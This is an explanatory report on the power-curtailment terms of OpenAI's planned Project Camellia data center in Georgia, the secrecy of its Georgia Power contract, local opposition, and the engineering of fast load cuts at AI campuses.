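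Some supporters of the White House pledge also describe it as an alternative to stricter rules, but they count that in its favor. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called it a much better approach than Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban new data centers. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors market solutions, liked that the pledge was voluntary and let companies choose whether to invest in generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates with utilities. These statements suggest that critics have some basis for linking the pledges to a wish to avoid stricter rules.

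Congress has moved to legislate on costs despite the promises. In September 2026, six months after the White House ceremony, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 and sent it to the Senate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) endorsed the bill's central principle, that customers of 100 MW or more should pay for the infrastructure upgrades they require, but argued that the law should treat all large users alike, whether or not they run data centers. The earlier pledges may have made the bill easier to pass, since the biggest companies could hardly oppose paying costs they had just promised to pay.

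OpenAI has responded to skeptics by saying it wants some of its promises to become law. In a policy paper released on 5 November, it called on legislators to require data center developers to cover their electricity costs and to limit their use of nondisclosure agreements with local officials. This departs from the position Sherrier described. Such laws would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because competitors would have to bear costs that it has already accepted.

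OpenAI asked for something weaker on power cuts. It proposed that AI companies get incentives to use less electricity when the grid is under the most stress, according to Deutscher. An incentive leaves each company free to decline, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that sites differ too much for a uniform requirement and that a reward will bring in companies that would fight a mandate. Geman reported that the Senate's permitting bill would go further by explicitly allowing states to require data centers to accept limits on their power use as a condition of grid service.

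## What is Project Camellia, and how much of its power may be cut?

Georgia Power may cut the supply to Project Camellia by up to 1,000 MW, or 31% of the roughly 3,200 MW that OpenAI has contracted for. The agreement runs for 25 years. Most of the terms that would show the cut's usefulness are in a contract that Georgia Power treats as a trade secret. These terms include how often the utility may ask for a cut and what happens if OpenAI fails to deliver it.

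### The campus and the size of the cut

OpenAI plans to build on about 1,400 acres in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, a logistics park near Rincon in Effingham County, at a stated cost of $20 billion. County leaders expect up to 1,000 permanent jobs and one of the largest private investments in coastal Georgia's history, according to Lannigan (2026) in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* that the current design has six buildings with a total of 4 million square feet of floor space. At full demand, the buildings would use about 800 watts per square foot, roughly what a small microwave oven uses.

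Georgia Power is to deliver the electricity in phases from 2028 to 2032. Kann (2026) reported in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* that the campus would then be the largest single user of electricity in the state, with 32 times the demand at which Georgia's special contract rules begin to apply. OpenAI expects to need at most 3,200 MW, and its actual use could stay well below that for years. In July, OpenAI said it still had significant work to do on the project's phasing, design, financing and operating model.

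A full cut would leave the campus with about 2,200 MW and free up roughly the output of one reactor at Plant Vogtle.

OpenAI equates 1,000 MW with the average demand of 700,000 homes, which works out to about 12,500 kWh a year each. That is close to Georgia Power's figure for a typical household, 1,000 kWh a month, which would make 1,000 MW equal to the average demand of about 730,000 homes. The Current GA (2026), a news site on the Georgia coast, used a similar conversion when it reported that 3.2 GW could power over 2 million homes. But many households use far more than that in summer, as Kann and Swartz pointed out. If the average home were drawing 3 kW when the utility called for the cut, 1,000 MW would cover only about 330,000 homes.

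### Who decides on a cut, and who makes it?

OpenAI and Georgia Power both announced the arrangement on 22 July, but they described it differently. OpenAI wrote that it was designing the campus to "proactively reduce its power consumption" before high demand affected households. Under that wording, OpenAI makes the cut and might also choose when. Georgia Power said in a single paragraph that OpenAI would reduce its own power use in times of high demand and that the utility would "have the ability to reduce energy delivered" to the site. By August, when PSC staff cleared the contract, WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, was reporting only the version in which the utility makes the cut.

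Most likely, Georgia Power decides when it needs a cut and OpenAI carries it out. The utility can see a shortage coming across its system, while OpenAI knows which computing can wait. If Georgia Power disconnected a third of the campus itself, it might stop urgent work or the cooling for machines that were still running. It could still keep a switch as a backup in case OpenAI didn't respond. Neither company said in its July announcement whether the utility will have such a switch, or whether OpenAI may refuse or delay a request.

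Some evidence suggests that Georgia Power has a firm right to the cut. The utility said the arrangement would let it invest in fewer new power plants to serve future growth, which would be reckless if OpenAI could refuse to cut its use on the day. The utility's phrase "under the 25-year agreement" also suggests that the right lasts as long as the supply does, unlike arrangements elsewhere that end once a utility finishes its grid upgrades.

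The companies also did not specify how bad conditions must be before Georgia Power can ask for a cut. In July both spoke of high demand, which occurs on many hot afternoons and cold mornings. In November OpenAI presented its wider program as help during extreme weather and other emergencies, which are much rarer. If Georgia Power can ask for a cut on any day of high demand, it could do so routinely, and might save fuel or avoid buying expensive power from neighboring utilities. If it must first declare an emergency, it may go a year or more without asking for one, and OpenAI would give up very little computing.

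### A contract the public can't read

Georgia Power gave the PSC a 100-page unsigned contract on 15 July, Commissioner Peter Hubbard told The Current GA. It is in Docket No. 44280, the utility's 2022 rate case, which anyone can search on the commission's website. The public copy is completely redacted. So are those of the six earlier contracts that Georgia Power filed under the same rules for large customers, Kann and Swartz reported.

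The signed version is no more informative. Jeremiah Haswell, Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs, sent it to the commission on 27 August with a one-page letter, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (Haswell, 2026). He wrote that the company was filing the contract "as trade secret in its entirety" because its terms were sensitive and covered by a nondisclosure agreement. The letter does give the exact amount of service, 3,210 MW.

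The day before, Georgia Public Service Commission staff and Georgia Power had signed a three-page letter explaining why the staff did not object to the contract. The letter, the commission's *Joint Statement* (2026), mostly concerns protecting other customers from the costs of serving data centers. It contains no terms for cutting the campus's power, but in it Georgia Power agreed to file a public summary of the contract within 10 days, by 5 September. Kann and Swartz found it unclear how detailed such summaries would be.

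The utility also agreed to publish a report every six months on its data center customers' performance and operations. The joint statement does not require these reports to list each cut that Georgia Power requested or how much OpenAI cut in response.

The secrecy drew complaints well before the signing. The environmental groups NRDC, the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked PSC staff to object to the contract unless Georgia Power guaranteed full transparency and strong protections for ratepayers, according to NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal conservation group, told The Current GA that complete redaction "strains credulity" when the campus's location and expected peak demand were already public. He wanted utilities to meet a stricter test before claiming a trade secret.

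Hubbard, a Democrat elected in 2025, told The Current GA that this one contract was far larger than what the commission typically approves in a planning case, yet had not received the same scrutiny. In those cases, outside parties can sign nondisclosure agreements, examine much of the confidential information, and challenge the utility on it. The elected commissioners did not vote on the OpenAI contract. After the commission's staff approved it, the Sierra Club's Hannah Baker argued that commissioners must be able to weigh in on future contracts (Winckler, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*).

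Georgia Power usually defends keeping contract terms secret by saying that disclosure could put it at an economic disadvantage. That is reasonable for prices, because if the utility gave OpenAI a discount for accepting cuts, the next data center developer would ask for at least as much. The argument is much weaker for the hours of notice or the number of cuts a year, which the utility could publish without revealing what it charges. Secrecy also makes the contract less useful to OpenAI as a model for other states, since another utility or commission can't copy terms it hasn't seen.

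### The missing terms

A contract like this normally has to limit the cuts. For example, under one of Georgia Power's existing demand-response tariffs, the customer and the utility agree on how many continuous hours a cut may last and the maximum number of cuts in a year. There is no sign that OpenAI's deal uses this tariff, but it needs equivalent limits, or OpenAI would not know how much computing it was giving up.

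If the contract allowed 10 cuts a year of 1,000 MW for four hours each, the campus would lose at most 40,000 MWh. If it allowed 25 cuts of 12 hours, the campus could lose 300,000 MWh, or about 1% of what it would use in a year at full demand. Both contracts would fit the public description, "up to 1,000 MW", although the second gives Georgia Power seven and a half times as much relief.

In the table, "no" means that the term is missing from the joint statement and from what the two companies have announced.

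| Term | Public? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut | Yes | Up to 1,000 MW |
| Length of the agreement | Yes | 25 years |
| Who makes the cut | Partly | The companies' descriptions differ |
| Notice before a cut | No | OpenAI says it will act before households are affected |
| Length of each cut | No | Nothing specific to this campus |
| Hours or cuts per year | No | Nothing specific to this campus |
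| Seasons | No | "Times of high demand" |
| Payment or discount | No | Regulators had asked Georgia Power to discuss savings for flexible customers |
| Penalty for failing to cut | No | The published protections concern early termination |
| Tests | No | OpenAI has promised a yearly audit of its commitments |
| Size of the cut during construction | No | Power arrives in phases from 2028 to 2032 |

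Georgia Power's planners keep a larger reserve for winter than for summer. Cold mornings can drive up demand for electric heating, and a contract that covered only June to September would not help then.

OpenAI may be getting a lower price in return. A December 2025 settlement between Georgia Power and PSC staff over new power plants required the utility to talk to large customers about flexibility, including "contract terms and cost saving opportunities", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The utility had to report back within 120 days. So Georgia's regulators were already asking for this kind of arrangement seven months before OpenAI announced one. If the contract includes a discount, its size would help show whether Georgia Power is paying a fair price for the cut.

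The most important missing term is probably the penalty for failing to cut power. OpenAI will sometimes have a strong reason to keep its machines running, for example when a cut would delay a new model or slow down ChatGPT at a busy time. If the penalty is smaller than the value of the lost computing, the company could be better off ignoring the request. The joint statement deals with customers that end their contracts early but doesn't mention customers that fail to cut their power.

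Regular tests would reduce that risk, since Georgia Power could find out in October, rather than on the coldest morning in January, whether the campus can shed 1,000 MW. It could also help that OpenAI promised in July to have an independent firm audit its commitments in Effingham County every year, with public results. Those commitments included reducing power during high demand, so the auditor ought to check that too.

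### How the cut would grow with the campus

A campus that draws 600 MW can't give up 1,000 MW, so the size of the cut in the early years depends on how the contract treats a partly built site. The companies have not published the size of each phase. The next table compares three rules the contract could contain, assuming the campus grows in five equal steps of 640 MW a year. Under the first, OpenAI always gives up the same share of its demand. Under the second, the first 1,000 MW of demand is non-firm, meaning Georgia Power may cut it. Under the third, Georgia Power guarantees the first 2,200 MW and may cut only what the campus draws above that.

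| Year | Campus demand (MW) | Cut if always 31% | Cut if the first 1,000 MW is non-firm | Cut if only demand above 2,200 MW is non-firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 640 | 200 | 640 | 0 |
| 2029 | 1,280 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2030 | 1,920 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2031 | 2,560 | 800 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 2032 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three rules allow a cut of 1,000 MW in 2032, but they differ widely before then. If only demand above 2,200 MW is non-firm, Georgia Power can't ask for any cuts before 2031 in this example, even though the campus would by then have added almost 2,000 MW to the utility's load. If the first 1,000 MW is non-firm, the utility could ask the entire campus to shut down in 2028. A developer in a hurry might accept that to get power before the utility finishes its new plants and lines.

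How much power the campus can cut matters most to the grid in the early years, because a new customer's load can arrive faster than a utility can build the capacity to serve it. OpenAI will also have the least experience running the site then. A contract might therefore start with a small cut and raise it as the campus passes tests, which would be sensible but would give Georgia Power less help at first.

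### The fight in Effingham County

Most people in the county learned of the project on 22 July, when OpenAI announced it. The company held an open house the next day, and protesters gathered outside. Residents there said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes, according to Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026). Local officials had kept the plan secret for months. Van Brimmer reported that they could do so because the county's zoning rules already allowed data centers on the site, so the project needed no public hearing before the parties made their deal.

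Protests continued after PSC staff approved the power contract on 26 August, and a few days later opponents gathered outside the county offices while commissioners heard from the public. Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026) lists power, water, noise and transparency among their concerns. Of these, the promised cut in power use addresses only the concern about power, and only in part. If OpenAI met the pledge by running backup generators, the noise could get worse for a few hours.

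The county planned to review the preliminary site plan on 14 September, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* (2026), but commissioners did not take it up for a vote until 3 November, Election Day. They then unanimously postponed the decision for two weeks. Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety. Richard Modliszewski, who represented OpenAI through Octans GA LLC, told commissioners that the plan was preliminary and many engineering details would come later, according to Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026).

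OpenAI returned on 17 November with a revised plan. It extended a 20-foot-high earth bank and a belt of plants meant to dampen the sound, and divided the campus into six buildings instead of four, without adding floor space. Burdette said the new plan put him "much more at ease". According to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026), the commissioners approved it unanimously while opponents in the packed room called out "shame, shame". Barbara Crowder, an 89-year-old resident, said approving the project was "a sin, a big sin".

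Burdette replied that he also often hears from residents who support OpenAI. They have some concrete reasons to support the company, which is paying for free lunches for every student in the county's schools and has committed to a property tax agreement that could let the county reduce or end its taxes on owner-occupied homes. OpenAI has also promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, or $3.2 million a year if the project lasts 25 years.

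At the same meeting, commissioners postponed until January a vote on a moratorium on new data centers. They said they needed to consult the county's towns and have lawyers refine the wording. They also took up a zoning change that would require a public review before the county approves a data center, with a vote due on 3 December. Residents had been asking for both measures since at least October. Both apply to future projects, so neither would stop Project Camellia. Van Brimmer reported that several other local governments on the coast passed moratoriums after OpenAI's announcement.

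Lawsuits are a more serious threat to the campus. Opponents have filed three, and the latest, from November, alleges conspiracy and racketeering. Plaintiffs have also asked a judge to void the land deal, according to headlines in the Effingham Herald. The Herald has reported from public records that OpenAI paid $773.6 million for the land. A write-in candidate who campaigned against the project in the November election received almost 1,000 votes but lost.

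The site plan was the second of three county reviews. The third covers a detailed development plan, and OpenAI must pass it before breaking ground. Crews are already preparing the site, and the company plans to start construction in early 2027. The development plan is due to include engineering details, so residents may get their first good look at the equipment behind the promised cut, such as how many generators or batteries OpenAI plans to install.

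## How could an AI campus cut its power use within about a minute?

Press reports of 3 November 2026 said that OpenAI's campuses could cut their power use within about a minute. Existing equipment can do this, most easily by combining batteries with limits on chip power. But the one-minute figure has no clear primary source, and no public information shows that it is a term of the Georgia contract.

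### Where the one-minute figure comes from

Neither Geman nor Newsroom America mentions a one-minute response time in covering the announcement. According to the passage Geman quotes from OpenAI's post, the company and each utility will agree on "how quickly" a campus responds, so OpenAI probably had not set one response time for the whole program. In Georgia, the two companies have not published how much notice the campus will get.

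Similar claims are common in the industry. Farrokh Albuyeh, an executive at OATI, which sells software to utilities, wrote in 2026 of a data center "that can move hundreds of megawatts inside a minute", referring to large data centers in general. The figure in the press is likewise best read as a statement of what the technology can do or what OpenAI is aiming for. AtmoGreen Studio's *OpenAI veut des centres de données capables de lever le pied*, a French article on the program, notes that the 1,000 MW in Georgia is planned and that no grid has received it yet.

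Speed matters most when a power plant or line fails without warning. If the utility has forecast a cold morning, a campus that takes 15 minutes to reduce its load is nearly as useful as one that takes a minute. During the Texas freeze of 2021, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 cycles a second, and nine minutes at that level would have set off automatic shutdowns and a blackout lasting days, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*. A campus that took a minute to cut its load would have done so eight minutes before that limit, but 15 minutes would have been too late.

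A data center that can cut its power use quickly might also be allowed to draw more power over the lines. Splight (2025), a grid technology company, proposed such a scheme to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Customers that could respond within 10 minutes could use a line up to its short-term emergency rating, the load it can carry for a limited time. A campus that took one minute would fall into this group and get no more capacity than one that took nine. Customers that could respond in under a second could use up to the full physical capacity of the grid. Splight has an interest in the proposal because its own product is meant to provide the sub-second response.

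### One cut, from the signal to the return

Suppose a power plant fails at 6:40 on a January morning, and Georgia Power asks Project Camellia to cut its power use by 1,000 MW for three hours. The companies have not published their procedure, but it would probably look like this.

The utility's control room sends an electronic message with the size of the cut, the start time and the duration. Software at the campus, usually called a controller, confirms that the message is genuine and reads the meters where the campus connects to the grid. If the campus is drawing 3,200 MW and the cut is 1,000 MW, the controller has to bring it down to 2,200 MW.

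The people who run each job have to label in advance whether the controller can slow or stop it, because there is no time to ask them during a cut. One team might allow its training run to slow by 15% but not stop, while another might let a job wait until the afternoon. The controller can keep an up-to-date list of available cuts and start at the top when the message arrives.

Within seconds, the controller sends lower power limits to some servers and pauses others. Batteries supply whatever the slower steps have not yet saved. The controller keeps reading the meters and increases the cut if it is too small. It should aim slightly below 2,200 MW, because the power used in training swings as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

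To hold the cut, the controller has to keep finding new savings, because some of the slowed jobs will finish and more people will start using ChatGPT as the morning goes on. Three hours is a realistic length for a cut. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, has described a project with NVIDIA in which data centers would do less computing, or do it elsewhere, for a few hours in very hot or very cold weather, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Data Center Expert Warns Gigawatt-Scale AI Buildouts Could Trigger Rolling Blackouts* (2026).

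The campus may return to normal at 9:40, but restarting everything at once could push its demand above the original level, because delayed jobs would compete with new ones and the batteries would need recharging. The controller therefore has to restart the jobs in groups and recharge the batteries later, perhaps overnight. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes a Phoenix trial in which a cluster of AI servers took 15 minutes to reduce its power use and later returned to normal without such a spike.

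### The methods compared

The table gives typical engineering values. OpenAI has not said which methods it will use in Georgia.

| Method | Speed | Depth | Duration | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power | Seconds | Perhaps 10–40% of the chips' power | Hours or days | Slower computing |
| Pausing training | Seconds to a few minutes | About 80% of the paused servers' power | Hours | Lost computing |
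| Delaying batch work | Seconds to minutes | About 80% of the affected servers' power | Until the work is due | Later results |
| Sending users' requests to another region | Seconds for new requests, minutes to clear old ones | Small unless servers also shut down | As long as the other region has room | Spare servers elsewhere |
| Batteries | Less than a second | Up to their rated power | Minutes to several hours | Buying and recharging them |
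| Backup generators | About 10 seconds to a minute | Up to their rated power | As long as fuel and permits allow | Fuel, pollution and noise |
| Reducing cooling | Minutes | A few percent of the campus's power | Often under an hour | Risk of overheating |

### Slowing the chips

Operators can usually limit a chip's power through software. The chip stays within the limit by lowering its clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second. At a lower speed it also needs less voltage, so a large cut in power can require only a relatively small cut in speed.

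The power a chip uses for switching its circuits is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If the voltage falls in step with the speed, this power falls with the cube of the speed. Some of the chip's power, however, hardly depends on the clock. If that part is 30% of the total, and s is the speed as a fraction of the maximum, then the chip's power as a fraction of its maximum is:

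0.3 + 0.7 × s³

At 90% speed, for example, the chip would use 81% of its full power. The next table shows the formula's results for several cuts. Its last column shows how much computing an operator would lose by idling some chips instead. This column assumes that an idle chip still draws 20% of its maximum power, as Smith and colleagues assume for servers.

| Cut in chip power | Computing lost by slowing all chips | Computing lost by idling some chips |
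|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% |
| 30% | 17% | 38% |
| 40% | 25% | 50% |

These results come from a simplified formula, so an operator would have to measure its own chips and jobs. A chip's voltage cannot fall below a certain minimum, and power cuts beyond that point slow the chip more. But some jobs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a slower clock barely affects them. The server's other parts, such as its fans and network equipment, may use as much power as before, so chip power would have to fall by more than 20% to cut the whole server's power by 20%.

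The chips in a large training run regularly wait for each other, so if the operator slows a third of them with a power cap, the rest soon have to wait as well. Applying the same cap to every chip on the job makes more sense.

### Stopping or moving the work

Pausing cuts each server's power use more than capping does. Before a pause, the operator normally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other data needed to resume training. Large training runs save checkpoints regularly anyway in case hardware fails. If a checkpoint is 14 terabytes and the storage system writes half a terabyte a second, saving it takes 28 seconds. That leaves some room within a one-minute deadline, but a slower storage system could miss it.

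The operator could also stop the job immediately and later restart it from the last checkpoint. If the job runs on 100,000 chips and saved its state 10 minutes earlier, it would have to repeat almost 17,000 chip-hours of work. For a short pause, the operator could avoid repeating work by leaving the servers on with the data still in memory, but this would save less power because idle servers still draw some.

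Batch work, such as processing large collections of documents or testing new models, is easier to interrupt because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. The operator can stop launching these jobs at once, but jobs already running may need a few minutes to reach a convenient stopping point. Finishing the delayed work later also requires spare capacity. If three hours of work piles up and the servers have only 10% to spare, they need 30 hours to catch up.

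OpenAI can't delay requests from ChatGPT users, but it could send some of them to another region. The extra distance would add only a fraction of a second to each answer. The other region would need enough free servers, and its grid would need spare power, which it may not have when a cold front covers half the country.

Moving requests elsewhere saves a limited amount of power because idle servers still draw some. On Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, an inference server draws about 36% of its maximum power on average and 20% when idle. Servers that could use up to 1,000 MW would therefore average 360 MW, and moving every request elsewhere would save 160 MW. OpenAI could save more by shutting down the empty servers, but they would then take longer to return to service.

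Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports estimates of revenue lost during downtime that range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. At $100,000 a minute, a three-hour outage would cost $18 million. A planned reduction in power use should cost much less, since the operator can keep its most valuable work running. Still, some customers don't want to take the chance. Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability at a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, Fortune reported.

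### Batteries, generators and cooling

Batteries let the campus draw less power from the grid without slowing any computing. Data centers already have them in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep the servers running when the grid fails. An engineer who designs these systems wrote in Power Magazine that the switch to battery power takes a fraction of a cycle, or less than a sixtieth of a second.

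UPS batteries typically last only minutes, because they are mainly meant to cover the gap until generators start. To supply 1,000 MW for four hours, OpenAI would need 4,000 MWh of storage. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $800 million, or 4% of the campus's stated $20 billion cost. The purchase might be worthwhile if it got the campus connected a year earlier. In a two-day winter storm, however, the batteries might have no chance to recharge between peaks.

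Using batteries to help the grid also conflicts with keeping them for backup. A campus that empties its batteries to help the utility has no battery power left if the grid then fails, and the grid is most likely to fail during the kind of emergency in which a utility asks for help. This helps explain why operators have hesitated. Kelly Morgan, who leads a data center research team at S&P Global (2025), called it "tricky and a little risky" for them to cut load or switch to backup power. An operator could reduce the risk by always keeping part of each battery's charge in reserve.

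Diesel generators can run for much longer. Many start within about 10 seconds, though bringing a large group up to full power takes longer. If each produced 3 MW, the campus would need more than 330 to replace 1,000 MW. At a typical 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, they would burn about 210,000 gallons in three hours.

Turning down the cooling can save only a little power, since all the overhead of a 3,200 MW AI campus, including cooling, would come to about 400 MW. The operator can turn some of the cooling down for a short time because the water in the pipes warms up slowly, and can chill extra water before a forecast peak. If the chips get too hot, they slow down on their own or shut off. Reducing computing before cooling is safer because the chips then give off less heat.

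### How the campus might reach 1,000 MW

This illustrative example doesn't describe OpenAI's actual plans. It assumes that the campus is drawing 3,200 MW: 1,600 MW for training, 500 MW for batch work, 700 MW for users' requests, and 400 MW for cooling and other overhead. It also assumes that idle servers draw 20% of their maximum power.

| Step | Saved after 1 minute (MW) | Saved after 15 minutes (MW) |
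|---|---|---|
| Pause 500 MW of training | 250 | 400 |
| Cut the power of the other 1,100 MW of training by 20% | 220 | 220 |
| Stop 300 MW of batch work | 180 | 240 |
| Send about an eighth of users' requests elsewhere | 10 | 40 |
| Let the cooling follow the computing | 0 | 100 |
| Run on batteries | 340 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The one-minute response depends mostly on the batteries, but they don't have to be large. If their share of the cut falls steadily from 340 MW to zero over the next 14 minutes, they supply about 40 MWh, or 1% of the storage needed to cover the full cut for four hours. A campus might already have that much in its UPS systems. So OpenAI could offer a fast cut without buying batteries that last for hours, if it accepted the loss of computing afterwards.

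The campus would lose about a third of its computing for most of the three hours, counting the delayed batch work. According to the formula, it could lose less by capping all the chips more deeply and pausing fewer jobs. But pausing a job does almost no harm if nobody needs the results until the next day, and an operator may prefer that to slowing an important training run.

The savings in this example depend on how much power idle servers draw. If they drew 50% of their maximum, as some experts told Smith and colleagues, pausing the same training and batch work would save 400 MW instead of 640 MW. OpenAI would have to cut another 240 MW elsewhere, and probably a little more because the cooling would save less too. It would also have much less to cut if the campus were half empty or if most of its servers were answering users' questions.

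### Will Project Camellia use diesel?

Tim Callanan, Effingham County's manager, said at a public information session on 26 August 2026 that OpenAI plans to use battery storage for backup at Project Camellia instead of on-site diesel generators. OpenAI has not publicly committed to keeping diesel generators out of the project. It had no representative at the session, Neuman reported, and Georgia Tech experts on the panel said they did not know what kind of backup the campus would have, or how much. OpenAI's July statement to residents, *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, doesn't cover backup power.

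Callanan's account is plausible, but such a setup would be unusual for so large a campus. Ahmed Saeed, a computer scientist on the panel, said that diesel generators are the most common form of backup, although some data centers use gas turbines, fuel cells or large batteries. His colleague Akanksha Menon said batteries are better suited to short periods and may not be practical as the only backup for a site that needs hundreds of megawatts. OpenAI might need less backup than a traditional data center, because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint after a blackout. The cooling and the servers that handle users' requests would still need backup power.

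The choice matters to neighbors because a generator relieves the grid by burning fuel near their homes. Saeed warned that diesel generators can cause more air pollution and noise if operators use them beyond their intended backup role. Demand response could lead to that, particularly if the utility asks for cuts on many days a year. Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun make a similar argument about the whole industry in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, though they work for Inlyte Energy, a battery company that would benefit if data centers chose storage instead.

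Local rules could limit the noise. The most common noise limits in Georgia's data center ordinances are 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, measured at the property line, according to Laura Taylor, an economist at Georgia Tech. Local governments can also restrict when operators test their generators. Before construction in Effingham, OpenAI has to submit a noise study covering the equipment it plans to install.

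EPRI's DCFlex project, which tests flexible data centers, may later include trials of backup generators that burn low-carbon fuels, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. Such fuels would reduce the generators' effect on the climate but not necessarily their noise.

### When a cut comes too fast

A sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid just as a sudden loss of supply can. Power plants briefly keep producing as much as before, so frequency rises across the grid, and voltage tends to rise most near the customer that disconnected. A swing of 10% can burn out motors and crash electronics, according to SemiAnalysis.

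On 10 July 2024, a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Northern Virginia, and the line's protective equipment tried six times to reconnect it. Sixty data centers in the area known as Data Center Alley switched to their own power supplies, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand in 82 seconds, and workers had to reconnect some of the sites by hand, according to *Data Centers*, a set of slides on how engineers model these loads.

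NERC, the grid reliability body, investigated and found that the data centers' own protection systems had disconnected all of this load, with none disconnected by utility equipment, Power Magazine reported. The systems worked as designed, shielding the servers from bad power. The problem was that so many of them reacted to the same fault.

The Virginia loss averaged about 18 MW a second. If Project Camellia cut its demand by 1,000 MW in a minute, the drop would be nearly as fast, at almost 17 MW a second. The important difference is that Georgia Power would have asked for the cut and could prepare for it. If a power plant of similar size had just failed, a quick drop in demand would bring the grid back toward balance. But if the utility were only preparing for an evening of high demand, it would not need such a steep drop. Spreading the cut over 15 minutes would reduce demand by about 1 MW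 a second and give power plants time to adjust. A good contract would set a minimum speed for emergency cuts and a maximum speed for planned ones.

Grid operators are increasingly worried about larger losses of load. Mike Bryson, who runs operations at PJM, said that one mass disconnection had caused concern but no emergency, and asked what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 MW, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). Some 3,000 MW of data center load later switched to backup diesel power after another line fault in Northern Virginia in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *As more data centers trip off the grid, ride-through rules gain steam*. Voltage jumped across the PJM region, but PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, said they had stabilized the grid within about 10 minutes and avoided outages. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to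 Build* reported that lights flickered from Washington, D.C., to Chicago, apparently in the same event.

At full demand, Project Camellia would draw more than that 3,000 MW. If a fault made the entire campus switch to backup power at once, Georgia Power would lose, without warning, over three times the demand it can ask the campus to cut under the contract. The settings of the campus's protective equipment may therefore matter as much to the grid as the promised cut. Regulators and engineers want data centers to "ride through" brief disturbances, staying connected unless the power is bad enough to threaten their equipment. Data center operators will soon have to file their protection settings, according to Power Magazine.

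Slides from a March 2026 meeting of a large-load working group at NERC (2026) list the settings for one family of UPS units. The slides are technical material for discussion, not NERC guidance. Between 85% and 115% of normal voltage, the units draw all their power from the grid. They can often do so at somewhat lower voltages too, depending on their load. If the voltage falls far enough, they switch fully to batteries, wait for one second of stable grid power and then return to grid power over 10 seconds by default.

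Returning over ten seconds is slow enough for a single building, but if 1,000 MW of servers returned over the same ten seconds, the campus would add 100 MW a second, about six times the rate of the one-minute cut. OpenAI could avoid this by bringing the servers back in groups. If ten groups of 100 MW started a minute apart, the full return would take a little over nine minutes.

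## Has cutting load been shown to work in real data centers?

Yes, but the trials with published results were very small. In the fastest of them, in London in December 2025, a cluster of AI servers drawing 130 kilowatts (kW) cut its power use by 40%, or about 52 kW, in about a minute. OpenAI has promised Georgia Power a cut about 19,000 times as large.

### The Phoenix trial of May 2025

The software company Emerald AI ran its first field trial in an Oracle cloud data center in Phoenix. Its Conductor software controlled 32 servers with 256 NVIDIA A100 chips (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*). Each chip typically draws up to 400 watts, so together they could use about 100 kW.

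Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the targets. The cluster had to take 15 minutes to reduce its load to 25% below average, then stay there for three hours. It then had to return over another 15 minutes without rising above its earlier level. Emerald AI tracked demand on each utility's grid and timed the cuts to the peaks, on 1 May for Arizona Public Service and 3 May for Salt River Project. Conductor met the targets both times. Both cuts were planned tests during real peaks, and the 25 kW saved was too small to affect either grid.

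Conductor chose which jobs to slow using labels that showed how much speed each job could lose, on average, over three to six hours. Flex 0 jobs, such as answering users in real time, could not slow down. Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10% of their speed, Flex 2 jobs up to 25% and Flex 3 jobs up to 50%. The team tried four mixes of jobs. For each, the table shows how many of the 32 servers had each label and how much computing the cluster would lose if every job slowed to its limit. Training here includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task.

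| Mix of jobs | Flex 0 | Flex 1 | Flex 2 | Flex 3 | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, some of it urgent | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, none of it urgent | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

Colangelo and colleagues report that all the jobs met their service guarantees, meaning they stayed within these limits. A Flex 3 job could run at half speed for hours and still meet its guarantee. That is reasonable if users have agreed to it, perhaps for a lower price, but it doesn't mean the jobs were unaffected by the cut.

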